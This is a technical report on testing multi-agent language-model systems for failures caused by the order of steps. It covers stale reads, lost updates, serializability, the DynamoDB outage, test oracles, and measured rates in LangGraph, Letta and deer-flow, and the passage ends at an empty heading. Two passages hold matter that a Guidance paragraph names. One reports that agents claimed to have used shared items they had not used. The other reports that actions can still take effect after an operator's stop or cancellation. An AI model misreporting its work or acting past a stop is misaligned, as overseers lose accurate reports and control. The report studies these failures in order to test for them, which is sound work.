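# Testing multi-agent AI systems for rare failures caused by the order of events

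## Why the order of agents' steps matters

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time, usually on parts of one job. Each agent is a language model running in a loop: it reads some information, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result before repeating. When several agents share files or records, the outcome can depend on the order of their steps, so a system that works in one order can fail in another. Engineers who build databases and cloud services have dealt with this problem for decades and have developed tests for it. This report is about whether the same tests can find such failures in agent systems before deployment.

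A language model on its own only produces text. To affect anything else, it makes a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software carries out, such as opening a file, running a query or sending a message. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tool calls as the only way an agent can observe or change anything outside its context, the running text of instructions, results and earlier output that the model works from. A tool call is a read if it only looks at something and a write if it changes something. Shared state is whatever more than one agent can read or write, such as the files of a software project, the rows of a database or the settings of a group of servers. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts an agent's mailbox as shared state, because other agents write to it when they send messages.

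Multi-agent systems already run at some scale. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on one shared codebase, and they produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin of the AI code editor company Cursor describes a week-long run that involved 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour.

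### The gap between reading and writing

An agent reads a file, the model generates text, and the agent then writes something based on what it read. According to Yang and colleagues, generation takes seconds to minutes, while the tool calls before and after it take milliseconds. During generation, any other agent may change the file.

One example involves two coding agents. Agent A reads a file containing a function named f_A and starts writing new code that uses it. Meanwhile, agent B tidies up the same file and renames the function to func_A. When agent A finishes, its code refers to a function that no longer exists, even though each agent did its own task correctly. The same thing can happen with messages. One agent broadcasts a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.

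A stale read is a value that an agent still relies on after another agent has changed it. Ordinary programs have stale reads too, but an agent's context is normally append-only, so a value stays there as the agent first saw it until the agent reads again or other software sends an update. Security researchers call the underlying weakness "time of check to time of use", and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents. One action checks the state of something and a later action assumes that it hasn't changed, which can cause a failure if it changed in between.

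In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) measured how a stale value affects an agent's answers. They prepared 40 question-answering tasks with the evidence in local files. In each task, they planted a false fact in the relevant file, let the agent read it, and immediately restored the true text, so the agent still had the false fact in its context when it answered. Three recent models answered 15, 20 and 24 of the 40 tasks correctly, whereas each answered all 40 correctly when the files were left unchanged. Adding a notice that the file had been modified raised the scores only to 23, 26 and 31. Because the experiment forces a change into every task, it does not estimate how often stale values arise.

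### Two agents and one record

The smallest useful example has two agents and one account record with a balance of $100. Agent A has to add a $20 refund, and Agent B has to deduct a $30 fee. Each agent reads the balance, calculates the new balance and writes it back, replacing whatever is there. The balance should end at $90.

That makes four steps. Agent A must read before it writes, and so must agent B, but nothing fixes how the two pairs of steps fit together. Each way of combining them is an interleaving, and there are six:

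| Order of steps | Final balance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | $90 | correct |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | $90 | correct |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | $70 | refund lost |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | $120 | fee lost |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | $70 | refund lost |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | $120 | fee lost |

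The balance comes out right only when one agent finishes before the other begins. In the other four orders, both agents read $100 and the later write overwrites the earlier one, possibly without either agent noticing anything wrong. Database engineers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, defines the same situation as two agents reading the same version of something and both writing as if that version were still current.

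The six possible orders are not equally likely, so four bad ones do not mean that two runs in three fail. If two agents each start at a random moment within the same hour and take one minute between reading and writing, they overlap in about 3.3% of runs. Two conventional programs that each take five milliseconds would overlap in about one run in 360,000, so the slowness of agents' generation makes this kind of failure much more common.

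Agents often don't start at random moments. If one program launches two agents together, they will overlap nearly every time. They may also try to use the same object. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in a shared project.

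### Counting the orders

Six orders are easy to check by hand. For n agents that take k steps each, the number of interleavings is

(nk)! / (k!)^n

where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. There are nk steps in total, and (nk)! ways to line them up if any order will do. But each agent's own steps have to stay in sequence, so only one in k! of the arrangements is admissible for that agent, and dividing by k! once per agent removes the rest. With two agents and two steps, this gives 24 / 4 = 6.

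The number of possible interleavings grows very fast as agents are added. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, three have about 5.6 trillion, and four have about 4.7 × 10^21. A computer that tried a million interleavings every second would need around 150 million years to get through the four-agent case. Ten steps is few for an agent. *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling groups of coding agents, describes a single session as making dozens of model calls, each dependent on the previous response.

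The formula comes from research on threads, the parallel strands of activity inside one program. In *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2007), Musuvathi and Qadeer wrote that a program may have as many possible executions as the formula gives. It overstates the number of different outcomes, because two agents reading unrelated files get the same results whichever goes first. Even so, it explains why repeating a test is a poor way to look for an order that causes a failure.

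Repetition has a second weakness besides the size of the space, because nothing steers a new run towards an order that earlier runs missed. The same machine, with the same load and start-up sequence, tends to produce similar timings, so a thousand runs may cover only a handful of orders. Software companies have long tried to get round this with stress testing, which means running programs under heavy load. Musuvathi and Qadeer objected that even after days of stress testing, the share of schedules covered "remains unknown and likely very low". *REINS* (2026) still finds that these faults are hard to expose through massive repeated runs with random disturbances.

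*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* describes a test of a software library at Microsoft that hung one night after many months without failing, even though the nightly test run repeated it several hundred times. When Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues reran the test in the ordinary way, it passed every time. They then ran it under Chess, a tool that controls the threads and forces each run into a different interleaving. The test hung again after 6,737 interleavings, in just over twenty seconds, and Chess could reproduce the hang on demand. They already knew there was a failure to find, so this is evidence more of how fast a directed search can be than of what it can find.

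Simply repeating runs is even less attractive with agents, because each run costs money. Carlini's compiler cost $20,000, or roughly $10 a session, and 6,737 sessions at that price would cost about $67,000. Test sessions could be much shorter and cheaper, but no plausible saving would make it affordable to cover 10^21 possible orders. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceFix* that agents' coordination rules can work in every observed run and still stall when steps happen in an untried order.

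### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers lost their connection to DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the Northern Virginia region. The programs at fault were conventional automated ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the root cause as a latent race condition, a fault that depends on the relative timing of concurrent steps.

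The failure began in the DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into network addresses. Two kinds of worker keep DynamoDB's entries up to date. A Planner periodically makes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three Enactors, running independently in separate zones, each pick up the latest plan and install it on one endpoint after another, where an endpoint is a named point of access to the service. An Enactor checks only once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the previous one. After finishing, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

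That night one Enactor was delayed unusually long partway through its list. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor installed one of these on every endpoint and began its clean-up. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it started but was now long out of date. The fast Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just gone live, and this removed all the addresses for the regional endpoint.

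The deletion also stopped every Enactor from installing anything further, so staff had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS data at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the start. Knock-on failures in other AWS services lasted until the following afternoon.

The system was mature, and its designers had considered simultaneous updates. Each change to an endpoint ran as a transaction, an all-or-nothing operation meant to keep the record consistent when several Enactors tried to update it at once. The transactions protected each write but not the time between the check and the write. What AWS calls "an unlikely interaction between two of the DNS Enactors" exposed this gap.

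Outsiders have since reproduced the fault in small models. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled one Planner and two Enactors and had a program search the interleavings of their steps until it found one that deleted the live plan. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that model and shows that the failure could not occur when an Enactor's whole job was treated as a single uninterruptible step, but did occur when the job was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both models make simplifying assumptions, and both came after AWS had published the cause, but they suggest that the order of a few steps was enough to produce the failure.

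For an Enactor, a long delay between check and write was abnormal. For an agent it is how the work normally goes.

Designers of agent systems have several ways to prevent such failures, but none is complete. According to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), most existing systems give each agent a private copy of the files and merge the copies afterwards. That works for code, but Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can copy a production database or a running cluster of servers this way. Another method is to use locks, which give one agent exclusive use of something. When Lin tried them, agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of between one and three. Failures can also occur when agents write to separate objects. Lyu and colleagues recorded a run on a live cluster in which two agents did so and still left a faulty software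 version in place, because one had copied a setting just before the other repaired it.

### Three methods and five premises

If prevention leaves gaps, someone has to test for what gets through. Distributed-systems engineers, who build software that runs across many machines, have three main methods:

- Deterministic simulation runs a system in a simulated world where time, messages, faults and randomness all follow from one starting number, the seed, so that the same seed reproduces the same run.
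- Schedule exploration takes over the choice of who goes next and deliberately tries many different orders, as Chess does with threads.
- Fault injection deliberately causes delays, crashes, lost messages or wrong responses during a test.

Some of these tools have already been used to test language models. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests how well a conversation survives a switch from one model provider to another. It uses a seed to fix the turn at which the provider fails in each of 150 conversations, so that both systems it compares face the same failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injects communication faults between agents, on the grounds that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use.

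The argument for using all three methods to find ordering failures in agent systems rests on five premises:

1. **Some failures depend on order.** There are agent systems that fail under some interleavings and succeed under others, with everything else the same.
2. **Order can be controlled.** A tester can decide which agent's tool call or which message goes next, and can make the system follow that decision.
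3. **The rest of the run can be held fixed.** When the tester changes the order, any difference in the result comes from the order and from nothing else. Language models put this under strain, since, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes, the same test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system.
4. **A search can reach the rare orders.** Out of a number like 4.7 × 10^21, some affordable method of choosing will hit an order that causes the failure.
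5. **The results carry over to deployment.** A failure found in the test could also happen in the real system, and a test that finds none is a reason to expect fewer failures there.

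## What counts as an ordering failure, and how a test recognises one

An ordering failure is a failure that appears or disappears when a tester changes only the interleaving. The tester holds constant the four other things that can change a run's outcome: the task, the starting state of the files and records, any faults such as a crash or a lost message, and what the models write.

In symbols, let T stand for the task and starting state, F for the faults, R for the models' responses and σ for the interleaving, and let V be the verdict on the run. The system has an ordering failure if there are two possible interleavings σ₁ and σ₂ such that

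V(T, F, R, σ₁) = pass and V(T, F, R, σ₂) = fail

A system that fails in every order has some other problem.

A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. If a tester fixes that randomness, each prompt leads to exactly one output, and this fixed mapping is called the response function, R. Agents with a fixed R can still write different things in different interleavings, because the order of steps can change their prompts. For example, if a different order makes agent B read a balance of $120 instead of $100, its prompt changes and its output may change too. R therefore has to cover prompts that never came up in the first run, which is hard to arrange with real models.

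Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, also treats each model call as a function of its inputs. This assumption matters only for inferring that an agent would have acted differently if it had seen the newer value. Khan's proofs about recorded runs don't need it.

### Failures that have other causes

The account with $100 can also end up with the wrong balance for reasons unrelated to order. Suppose agent B has to deduct $30, reads $100, and writes $60 instead of $70. This is a sampling failure, a mistake the model might not make if asked again and could make with no other agent running. A tester detects sampling failures by keeping the order fixed and rerunning the models with fresh randomness.

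Poor coordination between agents can also cause failures that don't depend on order. If a manager agent tells two other agents to refund the same customer, the customer gets two refunds whichever agent goes first.

Some failures need both a particular order of events and a particular response from an agent. For example, Agent B might sometimes reread the balance just before writing, which can save a refund that the same order would otherwise have lost. An ordering failure is therefore always defined relative to a particular response function, and a test that tries many orders with only one response function may miss failures that would occur with another.

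*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) compares simultaneous and sequential decisions in the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. A language model played each philosopher. In simultaneous mode, all five chose an action based on the same view of the table. In sequential mode, they took turns, and each saw what the previous one had done.

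Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of 30 simultaneous episodes and in none of 30 sequential ones. The researchers drew new responses for every episode, so they compared failure rates rather than running one response function under two orders. Still, sampling alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 55% of simultaneous episodes and 60% of sequential ones. In the sequential episodes, its philosophers kept choosing to wait, and time ran out, which looks much more like poor teamwork than an ordering failure.

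### Serializability

In the account example, it is easy to work out that the balance should end at $90, but for most agent tasks nobody writes down the correct final state in advance. Database engineers use a general standard for such cases, called serializability. A run is serializable if it has the same result as some run in which the agents acted one after another.

Lyu and colleagues apply the standard to agents that work as peers and split it into two conditions. Each agent must read what it would have read at its place in the serial order, and every object must end in the state that order would have produced.

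Serializability allows more than one right answer. Suppose agent A adds a $20 refund to a $100 balance while agent B adds 10% interest. If A goes first, the balance ends at $132, and if B goes first, it ends at $130. Either result is acceptable unless someone has specified the order. A final balance of $120 or $110 is a failure, because no serial order produces it.

Comparing a run with every serial order is slow, so engineers often use a graph. It has one point per agent and an arrow from A to B if any of these is true:

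- B read something that A wrote.
- B overwrote something that A wrote.
- B overwrote something that A had read.

An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any equivalent serial order. If the arrows form a loop, no order satisfies them all. In the lost-update example, each agent read the balance before the other overwrote it, so there are arrows in both directions.

A run is serializable if its graph has no loops, but it can also be serializable when the graph has one. Suppose agent A reads a price, agent B overwrites it without reading it, A overwrites it again, and agent C sets the final price, also without reading it. The arrows between A and B form a loop. Yet running the agents one at a time, A then B then C, gives the same reads and the same final price. A test based on the graph will therefore raise some false alarms.

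### A canary built from a bad image

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Each program runs from an image, a packaged version of its software. A faulty update had put three services, geo, profile and reservation, on the wrong image. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would later take a small share of live traffic.

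| Time | Step | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place | geo, profile and reservation have the bad image |
| before 4.5 s | Agent A lists the services | A plans to fix these three |
| 4.5 s | Agent B reads geo's image | B sees the bad image |
| 6.1 s | Agent B creates the canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | Agent A restores the three services | Only the canary still has the bad image |

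Both agents reported success. The canary had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alarm. At the next release, it would have started serving customers from the bad image.

Neither serial order ends this way. If A goes first, B copies geo after A has repaired it. If B goes first, the canary already exists when A lists the services, so A finds four bad images instead of three and fixes them all. The graph has an arrow from A to B because A listed the services before B added the canary, and an arrow from B to A because B read geo's image before A overwrote it.

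Keeping the agents' writes apart did not prevent this. Both arrows start from something an agent read, and separating the writes does not restrict reads. A check for conflicting writes would have found none, because A changed three existing services and B created a new one.

The researchers argue that a stronger model would have done no better, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems slightly too strong, because agent A's closing check listed the new canary and A decided it was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. An agent that read its task more broadly could have repaired the canary. The argument about serial orders also depends on A's behaviour. If A would have ignored a bad canary even if it had been there from the start, running B before A would leave the same bad state, and the measured run would count as serializable.

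The trace is good evidence for the first premise, though it shows only that such failures exist. The researchers took A's task from a benchmark and wrote B's task to conflict with it.

### Four common forms

Lost updates are the simplest ordering failure, and they happen in real agent software. Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory, lets several agents share one block of text. Khan had four agents add their next step to a shared plan at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared over six rounds.

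An atomicity violation occurs when another step runs in the middle of a group of steps that should have run as one unit. A lost update is a special case where the group is one agent's read and write. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that needs no second agent. A browser agent looks at a news page to decide where to click. While the model is generating its answer, an advertisement loads over the spot it chooses, and the click lands on the advertisement. The paper attributes the problem to browsers having no standard way to freeze a page while an agent thinks, so the agent can't look and click in a single step. Checking the page just before each action cut the time in which it could change unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

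An order violation occurs when two steps run in the wrong order because nothing enforces the right one. For example, an agent might publish a release before a second agent has finished testing it. Such a run can be serializable, because publishing and then testing is a serial order. It is wrong only because of a rule that testing comes first, so whoever tests the system has to know that rule to recognise the failure.

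In a deadlock, each agent holds something that another needs, and none can continue. The stuck philosophers are one example. Lyu and colleagues found another when they repeated the canary task with locks. B waited for the lock A held on the list of services, while A waited for the lock B held on geo.

Deadlock leaves no wrong value behind, so a test usually detects it with a time limit. This is unreliable with agents because a slow agent and a stuck one look alike from outside. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted an episode as deadlocked if the philosophers were in a true standoff over the forks or had not eaten enough after 30 steps. That rule put Claude's endless waiting in the same category as a circular wait. Recording the two separately would have made the results easier to interpret.

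### Khan's four anomalies

Khan describes four failures that suit the way agents work.

**Stale generation.** An agent writes something based on a stale read. If agent i reads at time rᵢ and writes at time wᵢ, and agent j writes to the same item at time wⱼ, the condition is

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

together with a difference between the value that i read and the value that j wrote. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it drafts the booking, the traveller changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th.

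**Phantom tool.** An agent plans to use a tool that exists when the agent starts generating but no longer exists when the agent calls it. For example, an administrator might remove a currency converter a few seconds after the agent chooses it.

In a **causal cascade**, an agent relies on work that another part of the system later withdraws. For example, a planner writes a plan, an executor carries it out, and a supervisor then cancels the plan. If the executor's result stays in place, it still depends on the cancelled plan.

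**Tool-effect reordering.** An agent issues several actions in one order, but they take effect in another. For example, it might ask for a file to be backed up and then deleted, but the deletion might finish first.

The flight booking shows a gap between these definitions and serializability. Booking the flight and then changing the trip date is a serial order, and it leaves the same records: a flight on the 14th and a trip date of the 21st. The run is therefore serializable, yet the traveller has the wrong flight. An example in *S-Bus*, an earlier paper by Khan, has the same problem. Two agents read that a project uses one kind of database, a third agent switches it to another kind, and the first two then write a migration script and test data for the old kind. Running the first two agents before the third gives the same files. To catch either case, a tester needs a separate rule, such as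 one requiring the flight's date to match the trip's.

### The ToolNode experiment

Khan demonstrated tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework for building agents. When a model makes several tool calls in one turn, a LangGraph component called ToolNode starts them all at once. After they have all finished, it lists the results in the order the model made the calls, regardless of which finished first.

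The test used five tools that have to run in sequence: create a database, set up its tables, load reference data, build a search index and turn on live traffic. The prompt described the task without telling the model to run anything in parallel. The tools were stand-ins with artificial delays, but the framework was the released version and the requests came from real models.

Across three models, 33 turns contained more than one call. The calls took effect out of order in 24 of those turns, and in some runs the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The transcript showed the requested order in all 33 turns, so a reader could not have used it to identify the 24 failures.

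Two controls suggest that timing caused the reordering. When every tool took equally long, the effects stayed in order. They also stayed in order in all 33 turns when Khan replaced the component with one that waited for each call to finish before starting the next. In this experiment, the agents' outputs were the same and only the order of effects changed, which nearly meets the formal definition of an ordering failure. The results also show that a single agent can produce this kind of failure if its tool calls overlap.

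How often the problem arose depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini grouped its calls in all 30 turns, Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Because the delays were artificial, the experiment gives little evidence of how often the problem would arise in a deployed system.

### Whether a stale value matters

A stale value does no harm if the agent would have done the same thing with the current one. For example, an agent asked to define a technical term may read the shared document first and then not use it.

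Khan measured how often the stale value changed the agent's decision by asking the model twice, with contexts that differed only in that value. In a controlled task, the agent assigned a support request one of three priority levels, and its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases (75%). Almost all the changes came from pairs of values on opposite sides of a boundary between levels, so the percentage depends on which pairs the test included.

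Khan then took stale reads from earlier runs of agents in different roles:

| Role | Task | Decision changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | assess a shared document | 43 of 43 (100%) |
| Engineer | resolve a support ticket | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Editor | write a definition | 0 of 100 (0%) |

In these cases the agent had read an empty entry that another agent filled in later. A reviewer with no document will go wrong, but the engineer could often work from the ticket alone. The roles also came from small artificial workloads, so the percentages describe these tasks and not editors or reviewers in general.

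A detector for stale reads can raise many harmless alarms. In the workload with the editor and the reviewer, it fired 143 times, but only the reviewer's 43 cases changed a decision. A test can sort the alarms with little effort by asking the model again with the current value and checking whether the decision changes. A more careful test would also ask again with the same stale value, to see how often the decision changes by chance.

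### An approval or a stop that arrives in the gap

Few studies examine the "time of check to time of use" weakness in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers devoted to it, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

Opportunities for such failures are common. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 everyday tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed had not changed. The 56 are tasks where a failure could happen, whether or not one did. In one set of tasks, the gap between the two steps averaged 1.7 seconds, and combining them into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught only 25% of the labelled cases in the benchmark's own sequences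 and 14% in the agent's plans.

An instruction can also arrive between an agent's check and its action. Suppose an agent must check for a stop message before deleting some old records. It checks, finds none and starts generating the deletion call. An operator sends "stop" two seconds later, and the deletion goes through a second after that.

It is hard to say whether this run failed. It is serializable, because deleting the records and then receiving the stop message gives the same result, but the operator will still feel that the system ignored an instruction. If the stop applies from the moment the operator sends it, almost any system will fail the test, since messages take time to arrive. But if it applies only when the agent next checks its messages, even an agent that checks once an hour will pass.

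Existing standards guarantee little about cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) compares several of them. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, the receiver attempts to cancel, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, the receiver may ignore the request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that even an acknowledged cancellation can race with an action that is just finishing, and work already waiting in another service's queue can still go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks and found that in all of them actions could still take effect during an approval pause or after a cancellation or timeout.

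According to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), an action can be safe when a system approves it but unsafe by the time it runs, because something else has changed in between.

A reasonable rule for testing is that no action may take effect after the system has confirmed a stop. To apply it, the test has to log when the operator sent the stop message, when the system confirmed it and when each action took effect. An agent that checks for stop messages more often will narrow the gap between checking and acting but can't close it. It is more reliable for the service that performs the action to check at the moment it does so. In a small set of test runs by Zhu and Wang, a late action got through when the system relied on cancellation alone, and a check at the receiving service blocked it.

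### Oracles

All of this assumes that a tester has a rule for telling a pass from a fail. Such a rule is called an oracle, and the four main kinds miss different failures.

**State invariants** are conditions the system's state must meet, such as "the balance is $90" or "no service uses the bad image". Checking them takes little computation and gives the same result every time. However, they cover only the conditions someone thought to write down. For example, an invariant for agent A's repair job that named only the three broken services would have held in the canary run.

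The timing of the check matters too. In the ToolNode experiment, the database exists and traffic is live once all five tools have finished, so a check at the end could miss the failure, which is visible only in the intermediate steps. A single score can be even less informative. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) reports that episodes could earn a high reward even when no philosopher ate.

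**Comparison with serial runs** doesn't require the tester to know the right answer. The tester runs the agents one after another in every possible order, and accepts a concurrent run if its result matches any of the serial results. Lyu and colleagues combined this with invariants by handwriting conditions for each of ten pairs of tasks that a run could satisfy only if it was equivalent to one of the two serial orders.

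Two agents have two serial orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so a tester can run only a sample. A concurrent run that matches none of the sampled orders might still match one that the tester left out. Free text is also hard to compare, since two good reports rarely match word for word. The method suits only agents that could do their jobs separately. If one agent has to wait for another's answer halfway through, no serial run of the two exists. The method also accepts any run that is serializable but breaks a rule, such as the wrong flight booking.

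**History checkers** examine a log of reads and writes instead of the final state. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) describes one for databases. The checker builds the graph of arrows from what the database's users observed and looks for loops. Deciding whether an arbitrary log is serializable is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large logs. An earlier checker became impractical beyond about 100 transactions.

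Elle avoids this problem by controlling what the test writes. Each write adds a unique number to the end of a list. If a later read returns 1, 2, 3, the checker can work out the order of the writes and which transaction made each one. Finding loops in the graph then takes time roughly proportional to its size. For logs of this kind, Kingsbury and Alvaro proved that any problem Elle reports is real, though it can miss some.

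Agents rarely write in such a convenient way. They often replace a whole file or setting, and the new value carries no trace of what it replaced. Kingsbury and Alvaro say that blind overwrites "destroy history". A tester can compensate by giving every version a number, but two gaps remain:

- Elle does not cover reads that search for everything matching a condition. Agent A's listing of the services was a read of this kind. Without it, one of the two arrows in the canary trace disappears, and so does the loop.
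- The log may not show what an agent relied on. *S-Bus* found that in its main workload, only 26% of the items that agents reported using in a step appeared in the server's log for that step. Keeping the log for a whole session raised this to 99.8%, although agents also claimed to have used many items that they had not.

Missing log entries can also cause false alarms. If a log does not record which operations the system later withdrew, Khan's check for causal cascades has to flag every value with no known writer, including harmless starting values.

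A clean history does not guarantee good work either. In one *S-Bus* experiment, several agents wrote to the same document. A model judge found contradictions in the final text in every run with conflict prevention on, and in 86% of runs with it off. The software had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other.

**Model judges** are language models that read a run's output and decide whether it is acceptable. They may be the only practical choice for free text, and they can be accurate on a narrow question. When Khan used one to decide whether an agent's decision had changed, it agreed with a human on 59 of 60 cases. *S-Bus* asked a vaguer question, whether an agent had really used a piece of information. Judges built on two different models agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and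 1 is perfect agreement.

A judge's verdict also depends on what it reads. A judge that read only the ToolNode transcripts would have seen no sign of the 24 reordered turns. Agent A was in effect judging its own work in its closing check, where it saw the faulty canary and dismissed it. Judges should therefore get the log of actual effects and the final state as well as the conversation.

A judge's answers can vary in the same way as an agent's. If it passes a run on one reading and fails the same run on the next, a changed verdict is not evidence that the order of steps mattered. Before blaming the order, a tester should have the judge score each run several times and set aside any run on which its verdicts disagree.

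## How often ordering failures occur in agent systems

Nobody has measured how often ordering failures happen in deployed agent systems. Published rates for related problems range from 0% to 100%, mostly because researchers set up the agents' work in very different ways. A test that pushes agents towards the same record can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how often users would encounter it requires data from ordinary work, which is much scarcer.

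### Rates under engineered contention

Khan ran three small workloads 100 times each with agents built on GPT-4o, using a detector to look for stale generation, meaning writes based on a stale read. The detector fired in every session with an editor and a reviewer, because the fixed turn order made both read a document before either wrote to it. It fired in 35% of sessions where three agents passed a support ticket along, and in 1% of sessions where a planner finished before an executor began. Khan presents these figures as a check on the detector and does not claim that they reflect ordinary use.

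Khan modelled six further scenarios on published examples for the agent frameworks LangGraph and AutoGen. These were closer to ordinary programs and were not designed to produce conflicts. Each ran 100 times. In five, the agents' tools kept no shared data, and the detector found nothing in 500 sessions. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace with entries for the task, progress and notes. The detector fired in 90 of the 100 sessions, and in 89 of those one agent had read a value that another agent then changed.

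Khan concedes that the contrast is partly built into the definition, since nothing can go stale unless agents share values that change. The 90% is also not a failure rate. In Khan's example, the executor read an instruction to plan and carry out the organisation of a file system, and the planner then changed it to an instruction to continue carrying it out. An executor would probably do much the same with either version. The agents also took turns in a fixed sequence here, so the study never compared two orders of the same run.

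### Logs from runs that nobody designed to fail

Khan also applied the detector to MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,242 annotated logs of multi-agent runs in seven frameworks. Each log first had to be translated into reads and writes, and a program could do this for 600 of them (48%). The detector found no stale generation in those logs.

If the true rate were p, the chance that all 600 logs would be clean is (1 − p)^600. This falls to 2.5% when p is 0.61%, the upper end of Khan's 95% confidence interval. The calculation treats the 600 logs as a random sample, which they clearly aren't, because 584 of the 642 logs that the program couldn't translate came from a single framework, AG2. Khan expects these 584 to be clean too, because AG2's agents mostly coordinate by sending messages, but calls this a hypothesis.

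A bigger problem with the 0.61% is that most of the 600 runs could not have failed in this way, because only a small fraction of the logs show an agent reading a shared value before a write. If, for example, 20 runs could have failed, finding no failures among them is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17% for such runs.

This also explains how one detector can fire in 0 of 600 logs and 90 of 100 sessions. The overall rate is a product:

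P(stale generation) = P(agents share changing state) × P(stale generation, given that they do)

The first factor is close to zero in the MAST logs and 1 in the shared workspace. Pooling Khan's six scenarios gives 15%, but this figure depends on the proportion of scenarios that had a shared workspace, which was one in six.

Khan examined 16 common ways of connecting agents to see which ones risk ordering failures. Khan counted a design as at risk if two agents could be active in the same step, with one reading something that the other writes. Six designs met this condition, including swarms, hierarchical teams and "blackboards" where all agents post to one shared space. The other ten did not, because their agents wrote to separate places, worked in stages or had their additions combined automatically. When Khan forced the agents in the six designs to run at the same time, the detector fired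 in all 20 runs of each, with three different models. It never fired in the other ten. These counts don't show what share of real systems is at risk, because the number of systems that use each design is unknown.

### Lost updates in LangGraph and deer-flow

LangGraph arranges agents and other pieces of code as nodes in a graph. Nodes in the same step run in parallel and share a set of named values, called keys. By default, a key accepts only one new value per step, so if two parallel nodes write to it, LangGraph stops the run with an error. A developer can prevent the error by adding a reducer, a function that combines the two writes, for example by putting both into a list.

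Khan found this error message in the issues or pull requests of 34 outside projects on GitHub. This shows that real developers run into conflicting writes, but not how often. The error is also a safeguard, since it visibly stops the run when a write might otherwise be silently lost. It appears no matter which node finishes first, so these cases are not strictly ordering failures.

Two other situations produce no error. In the first, a node reads a key while a parallel node is updating it. Khan reproduced this with a summariser that described the old version of a document while an editor was changing it. In the second, a later node overwrites a value that earlier nodes built up.

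The second of these happened in deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance. A bug report from May 2026 describes a to-do list that appeared during a run but vanished when the run finished. According to the project's own regression test, a later node returned an empty value for the list, which replaced its contents. Khan reproduced the loss without a language model. Two to-do items disappeared under LangGraph's default rule but survived with a reducer. When the project added the reducer, it conflicted with another component that had declared the same key with a different type. Removing the reducer brought back the original bug.

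The deer-flow bug is good evidence that a widely used application can silently lose shared data, but weak evidence of ordering failures, because the node that overwrites the list always runs after the nodes that fill it. An ordinary test could catch the bug by running the program once and checking the list at the end.

Khan's Letta experiment, which lost 18 of 24 additions, fits the definition better. The six that survived average one per round, as expected if the last agent to write erased the others' work. But Khan had asked the agents to write at the same time, so this rate too comes from contention created on purpose.

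### Overlapping work on GitHub

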